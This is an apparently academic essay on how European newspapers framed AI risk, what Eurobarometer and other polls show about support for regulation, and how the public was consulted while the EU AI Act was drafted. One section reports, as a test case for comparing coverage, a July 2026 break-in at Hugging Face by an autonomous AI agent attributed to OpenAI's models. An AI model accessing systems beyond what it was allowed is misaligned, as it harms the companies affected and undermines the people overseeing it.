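Overlap can again be measured as the sum of the smaller shares. If only the risks that González Arias and López García single out are counted, the overlap is between 48% and 52% for every pair of newspapers except *Le Figaro* and *Público*, where it is 38%. Including the other risks would raise these figures somewhat. Roughly half of what one newspaper warned of also appeared in a newspaper from another country. All the risks were global in scope.

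The largest gap is in "general disorder and uncertainty", the risk category closest to the dangers of frontier models, which includes threats to human survival and comparisons with nuclear weapons. It made up more than a fifth of the risk statements in *El País* but only 2% in *Le Figaro*, probably a single statement. Spanish readers of *El País* and French readers of *Le Figaro* would have had quite different ideas that month of what there was to regulate.

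González Arias and López García conclude that national contexts significantly influence how the press presents AI risk, but they studied only one newspaper per country, so they cannot separate the influence of the country from that of the newspaper. *Le Figaro*'s concern with manipulated opinion, for example, might reflect its country, its conservative politics (the other three newspapers lean left) or its own editorial choices. The sample is also small. Each newspaper has about 68 risk statements on average, so a share of 10% is about seven statements. One month's news can therefore dominate a newspaper's results. *Público*'s interest in copyright followed lawsuits by American newspapers against OpenAI, though González Arias and López García also suggest that Portugal's cultural policy played a part.

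In a much larger study, Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues used software to sort articles into 14 frames, such as economics, morality and security. Economic frames were among the most common everywhere. Media in EU countries put more emphasis than media elsewhere on policy, particularly the need for rules on AI, and on quality of life. This is the best evidence that EU media share some ways of presenting AI. But the figures combine all the member states, so they can't show whether the emphasis on policy is as strong in Latvia as in Germany.

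### How often catastrophic risk appears

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to identify harms in 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The model found harms in 16,312 of them. In Europe, 52% of the articles that reported harms mentioned societal ones, such as job losses and political deception, and 34% mentioned legal and rights-related ones, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. Existential risks, which include loss of control over AI, appeared in 9%, compared with 7% worldwide, and only the Middle East had as high a share.

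The European figures are mostly British. Allaham and colleagues used only articles in English that were free to read, and just six of their 27 countries are in the EU:

| Country | Articles |
|---|---|
| Ireland | 1,320 |
| Malta | 359 |
| Germany | 253 |
| France | 217 |
| Bulgaria | 54 |
| Italy | 26 |

Together these come to 2,229 articles, or 5% of the total. Britain supplied 4,846, more than two thirds of the European sample. It hosted an international summit on the dangers of frontier AI in November 2023, which may explain some of the attention to existential risk. Human coders who checked the labels also found that about a quarter of the harms the model had labelled existential belonged in another category.

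Spanish reporting on the AI Act gave such risks much less space. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez searched four widely read news sites, *El País*, *El Mundo*, *El Español* and *elDiario.es*, for articles published between January 2020 and August 2024 that named the Act. After removing duplicates and fragments from the initial 306 items, they coded 3,965 passages by theme. They assigned 343 passages to security and cybercrime, 277 to data and privacy, 206 to biometric technology such as facial recognition, 199 to bias and 135 to jobs. Existential and philosophical risks accounted for 32 passages, less than 1%.

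*El País* is in both this study and the four-newspaper one. In January 2024, a large share of its risk statements were about disorder, uncertainty and dangers to humanity, but such dangers hardly appeared when it and the other three Spanish sites covered the AI Act. The two studies use different categories, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Spanish readers met the most extreme risks mainly in stories about AI in general, and seldom in stories about the law that deals with them. Someone worried about loss of control could follow the AI Act in the news without connecting the two.

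García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, describe a perception that some technology companies promote long-term existential risks out of self-interest, and that this draws attention away from immediate harms and makes regulation harder. They also find people who play down the risks and try to discredit those who warn of them. In a 2025 article, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich dispute the claim about attention, stating in the title that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from AI's immediate harms. If they are right, newspapers do not have to choose between warning of biased recruitment software and of dangerous frontier models. Companies may still raise distant risks for selfish reasons, but this would damage public debate less than critics fear.

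### Country or political leaning

In a European debate, newspapers might divide by political leaning more than by country, as van de Steeg and Risse found in the dispute over Haider. AI coverage shows signs of this. In Allaham and colleagues' European sample, 52% of left-wing media's articles on AI harms mentioned legal and rights-related risks, compared with 34% across all European media. In Spain, the left-leaning *El País* and *elDiario.es* stressed human rights and ethics, while *El Mundo* and *El Español* put slightly more weight on risks in general.

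Worldwide, right-wing media mentioned existential risks slightly more often than left-wing media (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). In Europe, centre-left and centre-right newspapers differed little.

These findings do not show that the European left and the European right each have a position on AI. Left-wing media supplied only 2.5% of the European articles, or at most about 180, and most of the European articles were British. A later study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), reports significant associations between countries and the risks their media cover, but tests political leaning only on American articles. Researchers would need at least one left-wing and one right-wing newspaper from each of several EU countries to separate the effect of country from that of political leaning.

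### Who speaks, and to whom

In the four newspapers' coverage from January 2024, journalists and guest authors made 35% of the risk statements themselves. *Le Soir* relied most on researchers and other experts, who made 38% of its statements. Politicians made 17% of the statements in *Le Figaro*, 12% in *El País* and none in *Le Soir*, even though *Le Soir* is published in Brussels and EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act a few weeks earlier. Representatives of technology companies made 11% in *Le Figaro* and none in *Público*. In German newspaper articles on ChatGPT and similar tools between November 2022 and April 2024, scientists and businesspeople appeared most often.

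If politicians seldom speak about AI risk, readers can hardly learn which party would handle it differently. Follesdal and Hix worry about this lack of political contest.

Spanish coverage of the AI Act gave somewhat more space to corporate lobbying (79 passages) than to digital rights groups (62), but the newspapers often linked lobbying to risks and obstacles and presented the rights groups as watchdogs. A greater problem for debate is that the two sides seldom appeared in the same article, so readers rarely saw them answer each other. Coverage of the rights groups also varied by newspaper. *elDiario.es* often quoted groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of organisations from many countries, while *El Español* did not mention any such group.

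Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez also conclude that the articles seem to address politicians, experts and interested organisations more than the ordinary users whom the Act is meant to protect. Of the 3,334 passages they coded for tone, only 49 were educational or explanatory, while 1,094 were critical and 1,056 positive. The finding is plausible, but they inferred the audience from the text and did not ask readers what they understood. They also searched only for articles that named the Act, so they would have missed a clear explanation of how recruitment software discriminates if it didn't mention the Act.

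The finding matters for Lafont's objection to blind deference, because readers who get criticism without explanation learn that something is in dispute but do not learn enough to judge it.

The fourth condition is that newspapers treat speakers from other countries as people whose arguments deserve an answer. There is almost no evidence on whether they do. González Arias and López García recorded whether a speaker was a politician or an expert, but their categories do not distinguish a Spanish politician from a German one. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez compared companies with rights groups, and Allaham and colleagues and the Joint Research Centre's team did not analyse speakers at all. Nobody has counted how often newspapers quote people from other EU countries on AI, as Koopmans and his colleagues did for farming and immigration. Finding out whether anyone replied to those people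 would take further work.

### The missing countries

The published comparisons mostly cover large western countries. None gives separate results for a Polish, Nordic or Baltic newspaper, and Allaham and colleagues' only Nordic material is six articles from Iceland. These omissions matter because if people in Poland and Estonia hear about AI mainly as a Russian weapon, and people in Portugal mainly as a threat to authors, the EU average will hide the difference.

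Much of the material for a comparison already exists. The Joint Research Centre collects news in all 24 official EU languages, and its report recommends this kind of analysis for planning and assessing the EU institutions' own communication. The institutions could publish the results by country so that others could check whether their audiences hear about the same risks. Outside researchers could use *Infini-News* (2026), an open collection of 1.3 billion news articles with data on language and place of origin. Software could then compare dates and frames across all the member states. Comparing who speaks would be harder, because the software would have to identify each speaker and their country.

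### A test case from July 2026

Coverage of a single event is easier to compare than years of coverage. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The story suited a shared debate because it broke everywhere at once and concerned a danger that no country could deal with alone. The Commission was also due to gain the power to enforce the rules for model providers on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement.

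*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, published by the specialist English-language news site The Record, shows what a comparison of coverage would record. The article appeared after OpenAI's announcement, raised questions about liability and disclosure, and quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. One article in English is not evidence of how European media covered the incident. A handful of articles in four EU languages would not support a general conclusion either, but they could be checked against the same four points.

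| What to compare | Little sign of a shared debate | Stronger sign of a shared debate |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Some countries' media pick up the story weeks later or not at all | All report it within a few days of 16 or 21 July |
| Frame | One article is about share prices, another about Russian hackers | All discuss whether companies can control their AI agents |
| Speakers | Only the two companies and experts from the newspaper's own country | People from other EU countries, with replies to their arguments |
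| EU powers | No mention of the AI Act | An explanation of what the Commission could do from 2 August |

A Danish newspaper article would show real exchange between countries if, for example, it reported that a Polish minister wanted an AI model withdrawn and quoted a Danish hospital that used the model on why it disagreed.

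## What Eurobarometer and other polls show about attention to AI

Opinion surveys, especially the EU institutions' own Eurobarometer series, are the best evidence of what Europeans think about AI and how much it matters to them. Newspaper articles are evidence only of what they could read about it. Most survey questions about AI rules measure support, for example by asking whether governments should regulate AI. Pollsters measure the salience of AI much less often, by asking people to pick the most important issues from a list, so that choosing one means leaving out another. They hardly ever measure knowledge of the rules, by asking how much people have heard about them or how well informed they feel.

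### Support for careful regulation

The broadest recent survey, Special Eurobarometer 572, covered all 27 member states in February and March 2026. It found that 80% of Europeans wanted AI carefully regulated to ensure safety, even if developers faced some constraints, while 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible, even if this meant some safety risks, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026). In Belgium the figures were 80% and 18%. In Malta, 84% favoured careful regulation, as MaltaToday's *Malta has EU’s highest use of generative AI* reports. Malta also has the EU's largest share of people who use generative AI daily in their personal lives (38%, against an average of 20%), so heavy use of AI can coexist with strong support for regulation.

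In 2025 the pollster YouGov offered a similar choice to people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. In each country, between 55% and 73% thought effective regulation was more important, even if it slowed AI development, while between 11% and 20% preferred free development with less regulation. Support for regulation was highest in Spain, according to Euronews (2025).

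YouGov's majorities are smaller than Eurobarometer's, but much of the gap may come from people who took neither side. In a country where 55% chose regulation and at most 20% chose free development, at least a quarter chose neither, compared with only 5% in Eurobarometer. Among people who took a side, at least 73% chose regulation in each of YouGov's countries (55 ÷ 75) and 84% in Eurobarometer (80 ÷ 95). YouGov may have recorded more undecided answers because people find it easier to tick "don't know" on a screen than to admit it to an interviewer.

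The two questions also differ in who would bear the burden of regulation. "Some constraints" would fall on developers, and most people would probably accept them. Slower development might affect the respondents themselves, for example by delaying a medical tool by a year. Neither question mentions a price, a number of jobs or a product that people would have to give up.

Other surveys also found support for regulating AI. In Spain, 77% wanted more regulation (Ara, *77% of citizens demand more regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The research programme AlgoSoc describes a survey in six countries in which citizens were far less enthusiastic about deregulation than their governments. Support for regulating AI in general is therefore about as well established as any finding in European opinion research on AI.

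### Is Malta different?

Malta's 84% looks higher than the EU's 80%, but it rests on only 518 of the survey's 26,494 interviews. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* is the number of interviews. For Malta this comes to

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 518) ≈ 0.032

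or 3.2 percentage points. The range is 80.8% to 87.2%, just above the EU average, so on this calculation the Maltese would seem slightly keener on regulation than other Europeans.

But Eurobarometer does not use simple random samples. Its interviewers often visit several households in the same area, where people tend to resemble one another, and its analysts give extra weight to groups who answered less often. Both usually make the results less precise, a loss that statisticians express as a design effect. If the design effect is 2, a reasonable assumption, 518 interviews provide only as much information as 259 from a simple random sample. The margin of error grows by a factor of √2, to 4.5 points, and the range becomes 79.5% to 88.5%. Since this range includes 80%, the Maltese may be no different from other Europeans.

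The same caution applies to any ranking of countries. With about 1,000 interviews, typical for a larger member state, a result of 80% has a margin of error of 2.5 points, or 3.5 with a design effect of 2. Even if support were exactly 80% in every member state, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one of the 27 results fell outside its margin. A newspaper could then report in good faith that its country was unusually worried about AI, when the difference was due to sampling error.

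These margins also don't account for people who refuse to take part. In Malta, 81% of those approached agreed, one of the highest response rates in the survey. Where fewer agree, those who do may be more interested in technology or politics than those who refuse, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

### An issue that was not on the list

The usual measure of salience in the EU is a question in Standard Eurobarometer, a general survey that the European Commission runs twice a year. Interviewers ask people to name the two most important issues facing the EU. The Commission's *Public opinion in the European Union* (2026) gives results from 12 March to 5 April 2026. The conflict in the Middle East came first with 25%, followed by the international situation (23%) and Russia's invasion of Ukraine (20%). AI does not appear in the results. The closest item, threats to democracy, "for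 example through information manipulation", came ninth with 10%.

AI was not among the 15 issues respondents could choose from when asked about the EU, according to the survey's data annex, also from the European Commission. It was also missing from the lists of issues facing their countries and themselves. Anyone who thought AI was the EU's most important issue would have had to volunteer it as an "other" answer, and the share of people who volunteered anything rounds to 0%. The results therefore don't show that Europeans hardly think about AI.

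That 0% is weak evidence, as the same survey's results on unemployment show. In spring 2025, unemployment was on the list of EU issues, and 4% chose it. In autumn 2025 it was not on the list, yet "other" answers still came to about 0%. In spring 2026 it was back, and 3% chose it. When unemployment was missing, the people who would have chosen it apparently picked something else instead of naming it under "other". The share who would choose AI if it were listed could be at least as large without showing up in the results.

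Some concern about AI may also be counted under other answers. A translator who expects to lose her job to AI might choose unemployment, and someone afraid of AI-enabled cyberattacks might choose security and defence. The share of respondents choosing threats to democracy ranged from 3% in Cyprus to 34% in Sweden, where it was the most common answer. Some of those Swedes may have been thinking of deepfakes, and others of Russian broadcasters or foreign politicians.

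When pollsters do include AI, it can rank high. The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. This put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The result is a poor estimate for the EU because it combines all 15 countries, and only France, Germany and Poland are member states. Public First also asked about the next five years, whereas Eurobarometer asks about "the moment", so a German could reasonably think that war is the EU's most important issue in 2026 and that AI will be by 2031.

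A third kind of question asks people to rate an issue without comparing it with others. In Special Eurobarometer 572, 79% thought digital policy should be a priority for the EU. Based on this survey, the European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026) said that an "overwhelming majority" of Europeans ranked digital policy as a top priority. But people who rate digital policy highly can rate defence, housing and health highly too, so digital policy could still be near the bottom of most people's lists.

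The evidence therefore does not settle how salient AI is. Moravcsik's defence of delegation relies partly on voters' lack of interest in what the EU regulates, and they may well be uninterested in AI too. An essay in the magazine Social Europe calls AI a "low-salience but high-intensity" issue, meaning that a party could not build a coalition around it but could easily lose one over it. That is plausible, but Standard Eurobarometer 105 cannot confirm it. The Commission could find out cheaply by adding AI to the list for a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves.

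Salience can also change quickly. The share of Europeans who chose the Middle East rose from 9% to 25% in about five months. Public First and both Eurobarometers finished their interviews before July 2026. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, and the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August. The surveys therefore cannot show whether either event increased public attention to AI.

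### What people have heard

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report by the American Pew Research Center, compares 25 countries, nine of them in the EU. Interviewers telephoned people in these nine countries between January and April 2025. The table shows the share who had heard or read a lot about AI, the share who were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and the shares who had at least some trust in the EU and in their own country to regulate AI effectively.

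| Country | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned than excited | Trust the EU to regulate AI | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 52% | 35% | 47% | 47% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 71% | 70% |
| Netherlands | 46% | 34% | 68% | 68% |
| Sweden | 46% | 31% | 54% | 55% |
| Italy | 45% | 50% | 42% | 37% |
| Hungary | 38% | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Greece | 34% | 47% | 38% | 22% |
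| Poland | 34% | 37% | 44% | 53% |
| Spain | 30% | 39% | 61% | 55% |

Knowledge of AI and support for regulating it are not obviously related. Spaniards were the least likely to have heard a lot about AI, yet Spain had the largest majority in favour of regulation in YouGov's survey. The French had heard the most, but fewer than half of them trusted the EU to regulate AI.

Attention to AI can vary more within a country than between countries. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. The older group was also more worried, with 59% more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35. A Greek debate limited to people who already follow AI would therefore leave out most older voters.

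Hearing a lot about AI is also different from understanding its risks. *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, by Verian, the research company whose network carries out the Standard Eurobarometer interviews, reports that 64% of Europeans do not feel informed about the risks of using AI in scientific work, and 62% do not feel informed about its benefits. People may know more or less than they think, but these figures give little reason to suppose that most supporters of regulation have studied the subject.

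Pew asked about AI in general, not the AI Act, and the Commission's summary of Special Eurobarometer 572 gives no figure for awareness of the Act. This makes the 80% hard to interpret, because people with different knowledge and opinions of the Act would have given the same answer. Some may want a law because they don't know that the EU already has one. Others may know the Act well and think it too weak, or approve of it as it is.

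Evidence on loss of control is just as thin. In Public First's survey, losing control of AI was among the most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Special Eurobarometer 572 asked what held people back from using AI. The top three answers in the European Commission's summary were privacy, inaccurate information, and ethical problems or misuse. The question would probably miss fears about loss of control, because someone could be terrified that humans will lose control of frontier models and still use a chatbot every day to write emails.

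### Undecided or in two minds

Many Europeans have not taken a position for or against AI. The polling organisation Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in nine countries in 2026. Social Europe reports that 45% of respondents in Hungary and Italy, 44% in France, 43% in Poland and 41% in Germany gave a neutral answer about the merits of AI or said they did not know.

A neutral answer can be a considered one, so this does not mean that more than two fifths of people have no opinion. In Pew's survey, 53% of Germans were equally concerned and excited about AI, which is an opinion if they have weighed the benefits against the dangers and found them about equal. Fundación BBVA's *Estudio sobre actitudes hacia la Inteligencia Artificial en España* (2026) counted people with no settled opinion separately. Of 2,000 people in Spain, 49% were worried about AI, 16% were enthusiastic, 13% were indifferent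 and 21% had no settled opinion. So in a country where about three quarters favour regulation, roughly a fifth say they are undecided about AI when a pollster offers that answer.

Being undecided about AI is consistent with firmly supporting its regulation. Someone who doesn't know whether a new food additive is safe has a good reason to want a laboratory to check it. Social Europe interprets Mandate's results this way, as a demand for guardrails around a technology people are still undecided about. This indecision also means that many opinions on AI could still change, in either direction, once politicians start to argue about it.

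Opinion on AI and jobs divides along similar lines in different countries. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 adults in seven EU countries and the United Kingdom. On average, a third saw generative AI as an opportunity for their own job security, a third as a threat and a third as both. People over 30 were more likely than younger people to see a threat in every country, and women were more likely than men to see one in most countries. In Hungary, 29% of people who did not use generative AI saw it as a threat, compared with 16% of users. A worried office worker may therefore have more in common with a counterpart in another country than with a younger person at home. Cross-border groups with shared views helped to create a common debate in the Haider affair, but nobody has yet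 organised such groups around AI.

### Trust in the EU as a regulator

Pew's question about trust comes closest to measuring legitimacy in the sociological sense, the belief that an authority has a right to act. Across the nine member states, the median share who trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively was 54%. Greeks, Spaniards and Italians were more likely to trust the EU on this than their own country, while Poles were more likely to trust Poland. In the other countries the two figures were close.

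Much of this trust probably reflects people's general attitude to the EU. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Germany, the figure was 43% among supporters of the far-right party Alternative for Germany and 78% among everyone else. Few respondents could have based their answers on the AI Office, which was less than a year old when Pew began its interviews and could not yet enforce anything.

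General trust in the EU does not always extend to its regulation of AI, however. In Standard Eurobarometer 105, 69% of Swedes trusted the EU. A year earlier, only 54% had trusted it to regulate AI, while 27% distrusted it to do so and 18% were not sure. The difference could also come from the year between the surveys or the wording of the questions.

The people most worried about AI are often the least likely to trust the regulator. In Greece, 62% of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. This makes it harder to justify the AI Act by the public's fear of AI, since the people who fear it are also the hardest to convince that the EU can protect them. Confidence may be growing, though. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents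 to Special Eurobarometer 572 thought the EU protected their digital rights well, up from 44% a year earlier. The sample is large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise, but the question covers far more than AI.

### Agreement bias and who chooses the questions

Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads to them, either to be polite or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. A Eurobarometer on AI at work shows why this agreement bias is a concern. CEPIS's *New Eurobarometer Report* states that 70% believed that AI and robots increased productivity, and 84% thought that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. Verian adds that 66% of Europeans feared AI would replace more jobs than it created. These three views are compatible, so a person could agree with all of them either sincerely or because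 of agreement bias.

The likely effect depends on the size of the majority. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agree with every statement. If the survey reports total agreement *T*, agreement among everyone else is

(*T* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

If *a* is 10%, the 84% who want careful management falls only to 82%. Even if *a* is 30%, which would be very high, it falls to 77%. But at 30%, the 66% who fear for jobs would fall to 51%, barely a majority. Agreement bias can therefore easily create a small majority, but it is a poor explanation of a very large one.

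The tendency to agree with any statement may not have affected the 80% at all. The shares for and against careful regulation add up to 95% in the EU and 98% in Belgium, which suggests that people had to choose between two statements and could not agree with both. The wording still somewhat favours careful regulation, because that option is meant "to ensure safety" while the other involves accepting "some safety risks". Few people want to oppose safety, especially in a face-to-face interview.

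The sponsor also chooses the survey's questions. The European Commission's *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025), the report on the previous year's survey, says that the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology requested it. The AI Office is part of this department. Outside contractors conduct Eurobarometer's interviews and analysis, and there is no sign that anyone manipulated the results. But a department naturally asks about things that are useful to it. A question about the "barriers" that keep people from using AI is useful if the aim is to increase its use. A question about whether the Commission should have the power to withdraw a popular model might produce an inconvenient answer.

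Red.es, a body attached to the Spanish government, co-sponsored the Spanish survey that found 77% in favour of more regulation, and the government had its own digital agenda to promote. Sponsorship is not a reason to discard either result, since YouGov found large majorities for regulation with different wording. It matters more for which questions get asked, and nobody paid to ask, for example, how much catastrophic risk people would accept.

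News reports can change the meaning of poll results even when the questions are good. In Special Eurobarometer 572, 87% of Europeans agreed that online manipulation, such as disinformation, foreign interference, AI-generated content and deepfakes, threatened democracy. The Brussels Times reported that they agreed AI was a threat to democracy. Euronews reported that half of Spaniards expected AI to have a positive impact on economic growth in Europe, but according to YouGov, half expected a positive impact on society and only 39% expected one on the economy. Both mistakes are minor, but if newspapers in different countries misreport the same poll in different ways, their readers will begin discussing AI with different beliefs about what Europeans think.

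### Whether agreement without debate is consent

The finding that 80% of Europeans want careful regulation of AI gives some support to the view that they have consented to the AI Act, whether or not they have debated it. Surveys give a cleaner in Porto the same weight as a lobbyist in Brussels, whereas consultations mostly attract people with a professional interest. The majority has also appeared in surveys with different wordings and sponsors, and in different countries. If surveys had found 80% against regulation, the Act's defenders would have had a serious problem. The results are good evidence that the EU is not regulating AI against the known wishes of its citizens.

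However, people can only consent to something specific, and careful regulation could mean many things. When the survey came out in June 2026, Parliament had just approved the AI Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules. A Commission spokesperson told The Brussels Times that the changes showed the EU was listening to citizens' concerns, while campaigners protested that the EU was tearing up the rules that protect them. Both sides could say they wanted careful regulation, so the 80% figure does not show which of them the public agreed with.

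People also need to know what they would be giving up before their support for regulation can count as consent. Pollsters could test how firm that support is by giving a random half of their sample the best argument against regulation, including a realistic trade-off, before asking the question. If support fell from 80% to 75%, it would be reasonable to treat the original answer as a settled view, but a fall to 45% would mean the original answer showed only what people say before they have heard the other side.

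Most supporters have probably never had to defend their view to someone who disagreed. In Standard Eurobarometer 105, only 17% of Europeans said they frequently discussed European politics with friends or relatives, and 30% said they never did. For national politics, the figures were 26% and 19%. In France, 49% never discussed European politics, compared with 9% in Sweden. The figures on European politics cover all subjects, so the share who discuss the EU's rules on AI must be much smaller. Most people's friends and relatives live in the same country, so few of these conversations can have exposed them to arguments from other member states.

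Broad support for regulating AI is a fairly good reason for the EU to have a regulator, even if people have discussed it little, but a much weaker reason for accepting any particular level of risk. People who would accept very different risks from frontier models can all tell an interviewer that AI should be carefully regulated.

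## How the public was heard while the AI Act was written and amended

Legislators can learn from a poll that most people want AI regulated carefully, but not whether recruitment software belongs on the high-risk list or what a company must do before it releases a frontier model. People who wanted a say in those choices had to answer a consultation, persuade a member of the European Parliament, lobby a government or get onto an expert group. Businesses did all of these things, but very few private citizens did any of them. Neither group could attend the meetings where some of the most important choices were made.

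### Experts first, then a questionnaire

The Commission began by appointing 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the group included only four ethicists, and that industry representatives had objected to "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He lost that argument in the group, but the AI Act now prohibits social scoring, one of the uses he wanted to rule out.

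The guidelines influenced the legislation, although they were not binding. When the group finished a checklist for companies in 2020, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said its input would feed into the Commission's work on a legal framework, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

Elected politicians had also asked for a law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposed AI Act, cites calls from the European Council, where the heads of government meet, and a Parliament resolution of October 2020 that included its own draft regulation. The idea therefore did not come from Commission officials alone, which matters for the Act's legitimacy.

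The public's first formal chance to comment was the consultation on the Commission's White Paper on AI, from February to June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. It asked about support for AI, options for regulating it, and safety and liability, according to Wahl's (2020) summary of the interim results. The Commission eventually counted 1,215 contributions. Of the respondents, 42% wanted new legislation, another 33% thought existing laws might need changes, and only 3% considered current law fully sufficient.

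The next table compares these respondents with those who answered a 2025 questionnaire on the Apply AI Strategy, one of the consultations behind the AI Omnibus. The 2025 figures come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

| Respondents | White Paper, 2020 | Apply AI Strategy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 352 (29%) | 131 (57%) |
| Individuals | 406 (33%) | 43 (19%) |
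| NGOs, trade unions and consumer groups | 160 (13%) | 18 (8%) |
| Universities and research institutes | 152 (13%) | 15 (7%) |
| Public authorities | 73 (6%) | 10 (4%) |
| Others | 72 (6%) | 13 (6%) |
| Total | 1,215 | 230 |

The business share nearly doubled, partly because the Apply AI Strategy was about getting more organisations to use AI, and companies have more to say about that than private individuals do. But the Commission used the answers to prepare changes to a law that also protects individuals.

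Even in 2020, fewer than one EU resident in a million took part as an individual, so the results shouldn't be read as a measure of public opinion. Consultations are better at finding problems that officials have missed, and one good letter from a patients' group can be more useful for this than many multiple-choice answers.

Figures by country are also a poor guide to public opinion in each country. In 2025, more responses came from Belgium than from any other country, presumably because many European associations are based in Brussels.

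### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021 and took comments until August, receiving 304. Parliament and the Council, which work very differently, then took over the proposal.

Much of Parliament's work took place in public. According to *Artificial intelligence act*, an early parliamentary briefing, the lead negotiator was Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. The members following the law for other political groups came from Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Czechia. A Dutch Green and a Polish conservative therefore had to answer each other's arguments about AI, which Dutch and Polish newspapers rarely do. Members tabled more than 3,000 amendments, all of them published. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and voters could look up how their own representatives had voted.

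The Council was harder to follow. Ministers debate legislation in public, but civil servants do most of the negotiating beforehand in working parties. In autumn 2021, for example, 17 governments sent written comments on much of the draft. The document that collects them, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), carried a restricted marking, and the Council made part of it public only in January 2022, three months after the deadline for comments. A Finn who disagreed with Finland's position would have had to know about it in October to influence it.

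From June to December 2023, Parliament and the Council settled their differences in "trilogues", closed meetings between small teams from both institutions and the Commission. The EU's General Court had ruled in 2018 that Parliament may not have a general rule of refusing access to trilogue documents. But citizens have to request them, and the institution has 15 working days to answer, by which time the negotiators may have moved on.

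There are good reasons for some secrecy. Negotiators are more likely to make concessions when they can propose compromises in private. National coalition governments also negotiate in private, and voters judge them on the result. Secrecy is harder to defend when negotiators introduce something that neither side has put to the public, as happened with general-purpose models.

### How the rules for general-purpose models got in

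The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by its use, so a model that could both write poems and sort job applications had no obvious place in it. The Council began to change this before ChatGPT, which is often credited with the change. A draft from November 2021 mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt them, and a French draft of May 2022 subjected some of them to requirements. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers agreed on the Council's position. It did change Parliament's position and drew more attention to the question.

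| Date | Rules for general-purpose models | What the public could see and do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | None | Comment until August, but on a text that did not mention the subject |
| November 2021 to November 2022 | Council drafts first exempt such systems, then cover some of them | Read leaks and partly released documents |
| 6 December 2022 | Council position: some high-risk requirements, with details left to the Commission | Read the text and lobby national governments or Parliament |
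| 14 June 2023 | Parliament position: duties for all "foundation models", including limits on risks to health, rights and democracy | Follow committee meetings, contact members, check their votes |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy propose self-regulation | Read press reports, with about three weeks before the final talks |
| 6 to 8 December 2023 | Agreement on duties for all models and heavier ones above 10^25 operations | Nothing until the talks ended |
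| January to March 2024 | Final text | Read a leaked version from 22 January; ask members to accept or reject the whole law |

Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy issued a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding rules for the models themselves. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising model developers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, publicly criticised strict rules. Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the binding rules, and the December agreement kept them, though in a narrower form than Parliament had wanted. The member states endorsed the agreement unanimously in February 2024, and Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

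In one respect the episode shows national democracy at work. Three elected governments defended what they saw as their countries' interests, journalists reported it, and an elected Parliament resisted. A German could have read about her government's position in November and, if she thought it put a start-up ahead of public safety, complained to a member of the Bundestag. But she would have had to act quickly and know what a foundation model was.

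The threshold of 10^25 operations is a more difficult case because it decides which companies have the heaviest duties, yet it was in neither the Council's published position nor Parliament's. Negotiators settled on it in the closed talks. After that, anyone who thought it should be ten times higher or lower could only ask members of Parliament to vote against the entire law, which has more than a hundred articles. Hardly any member would give up the law's other provisions, such as the ban on social scoring, over this number.

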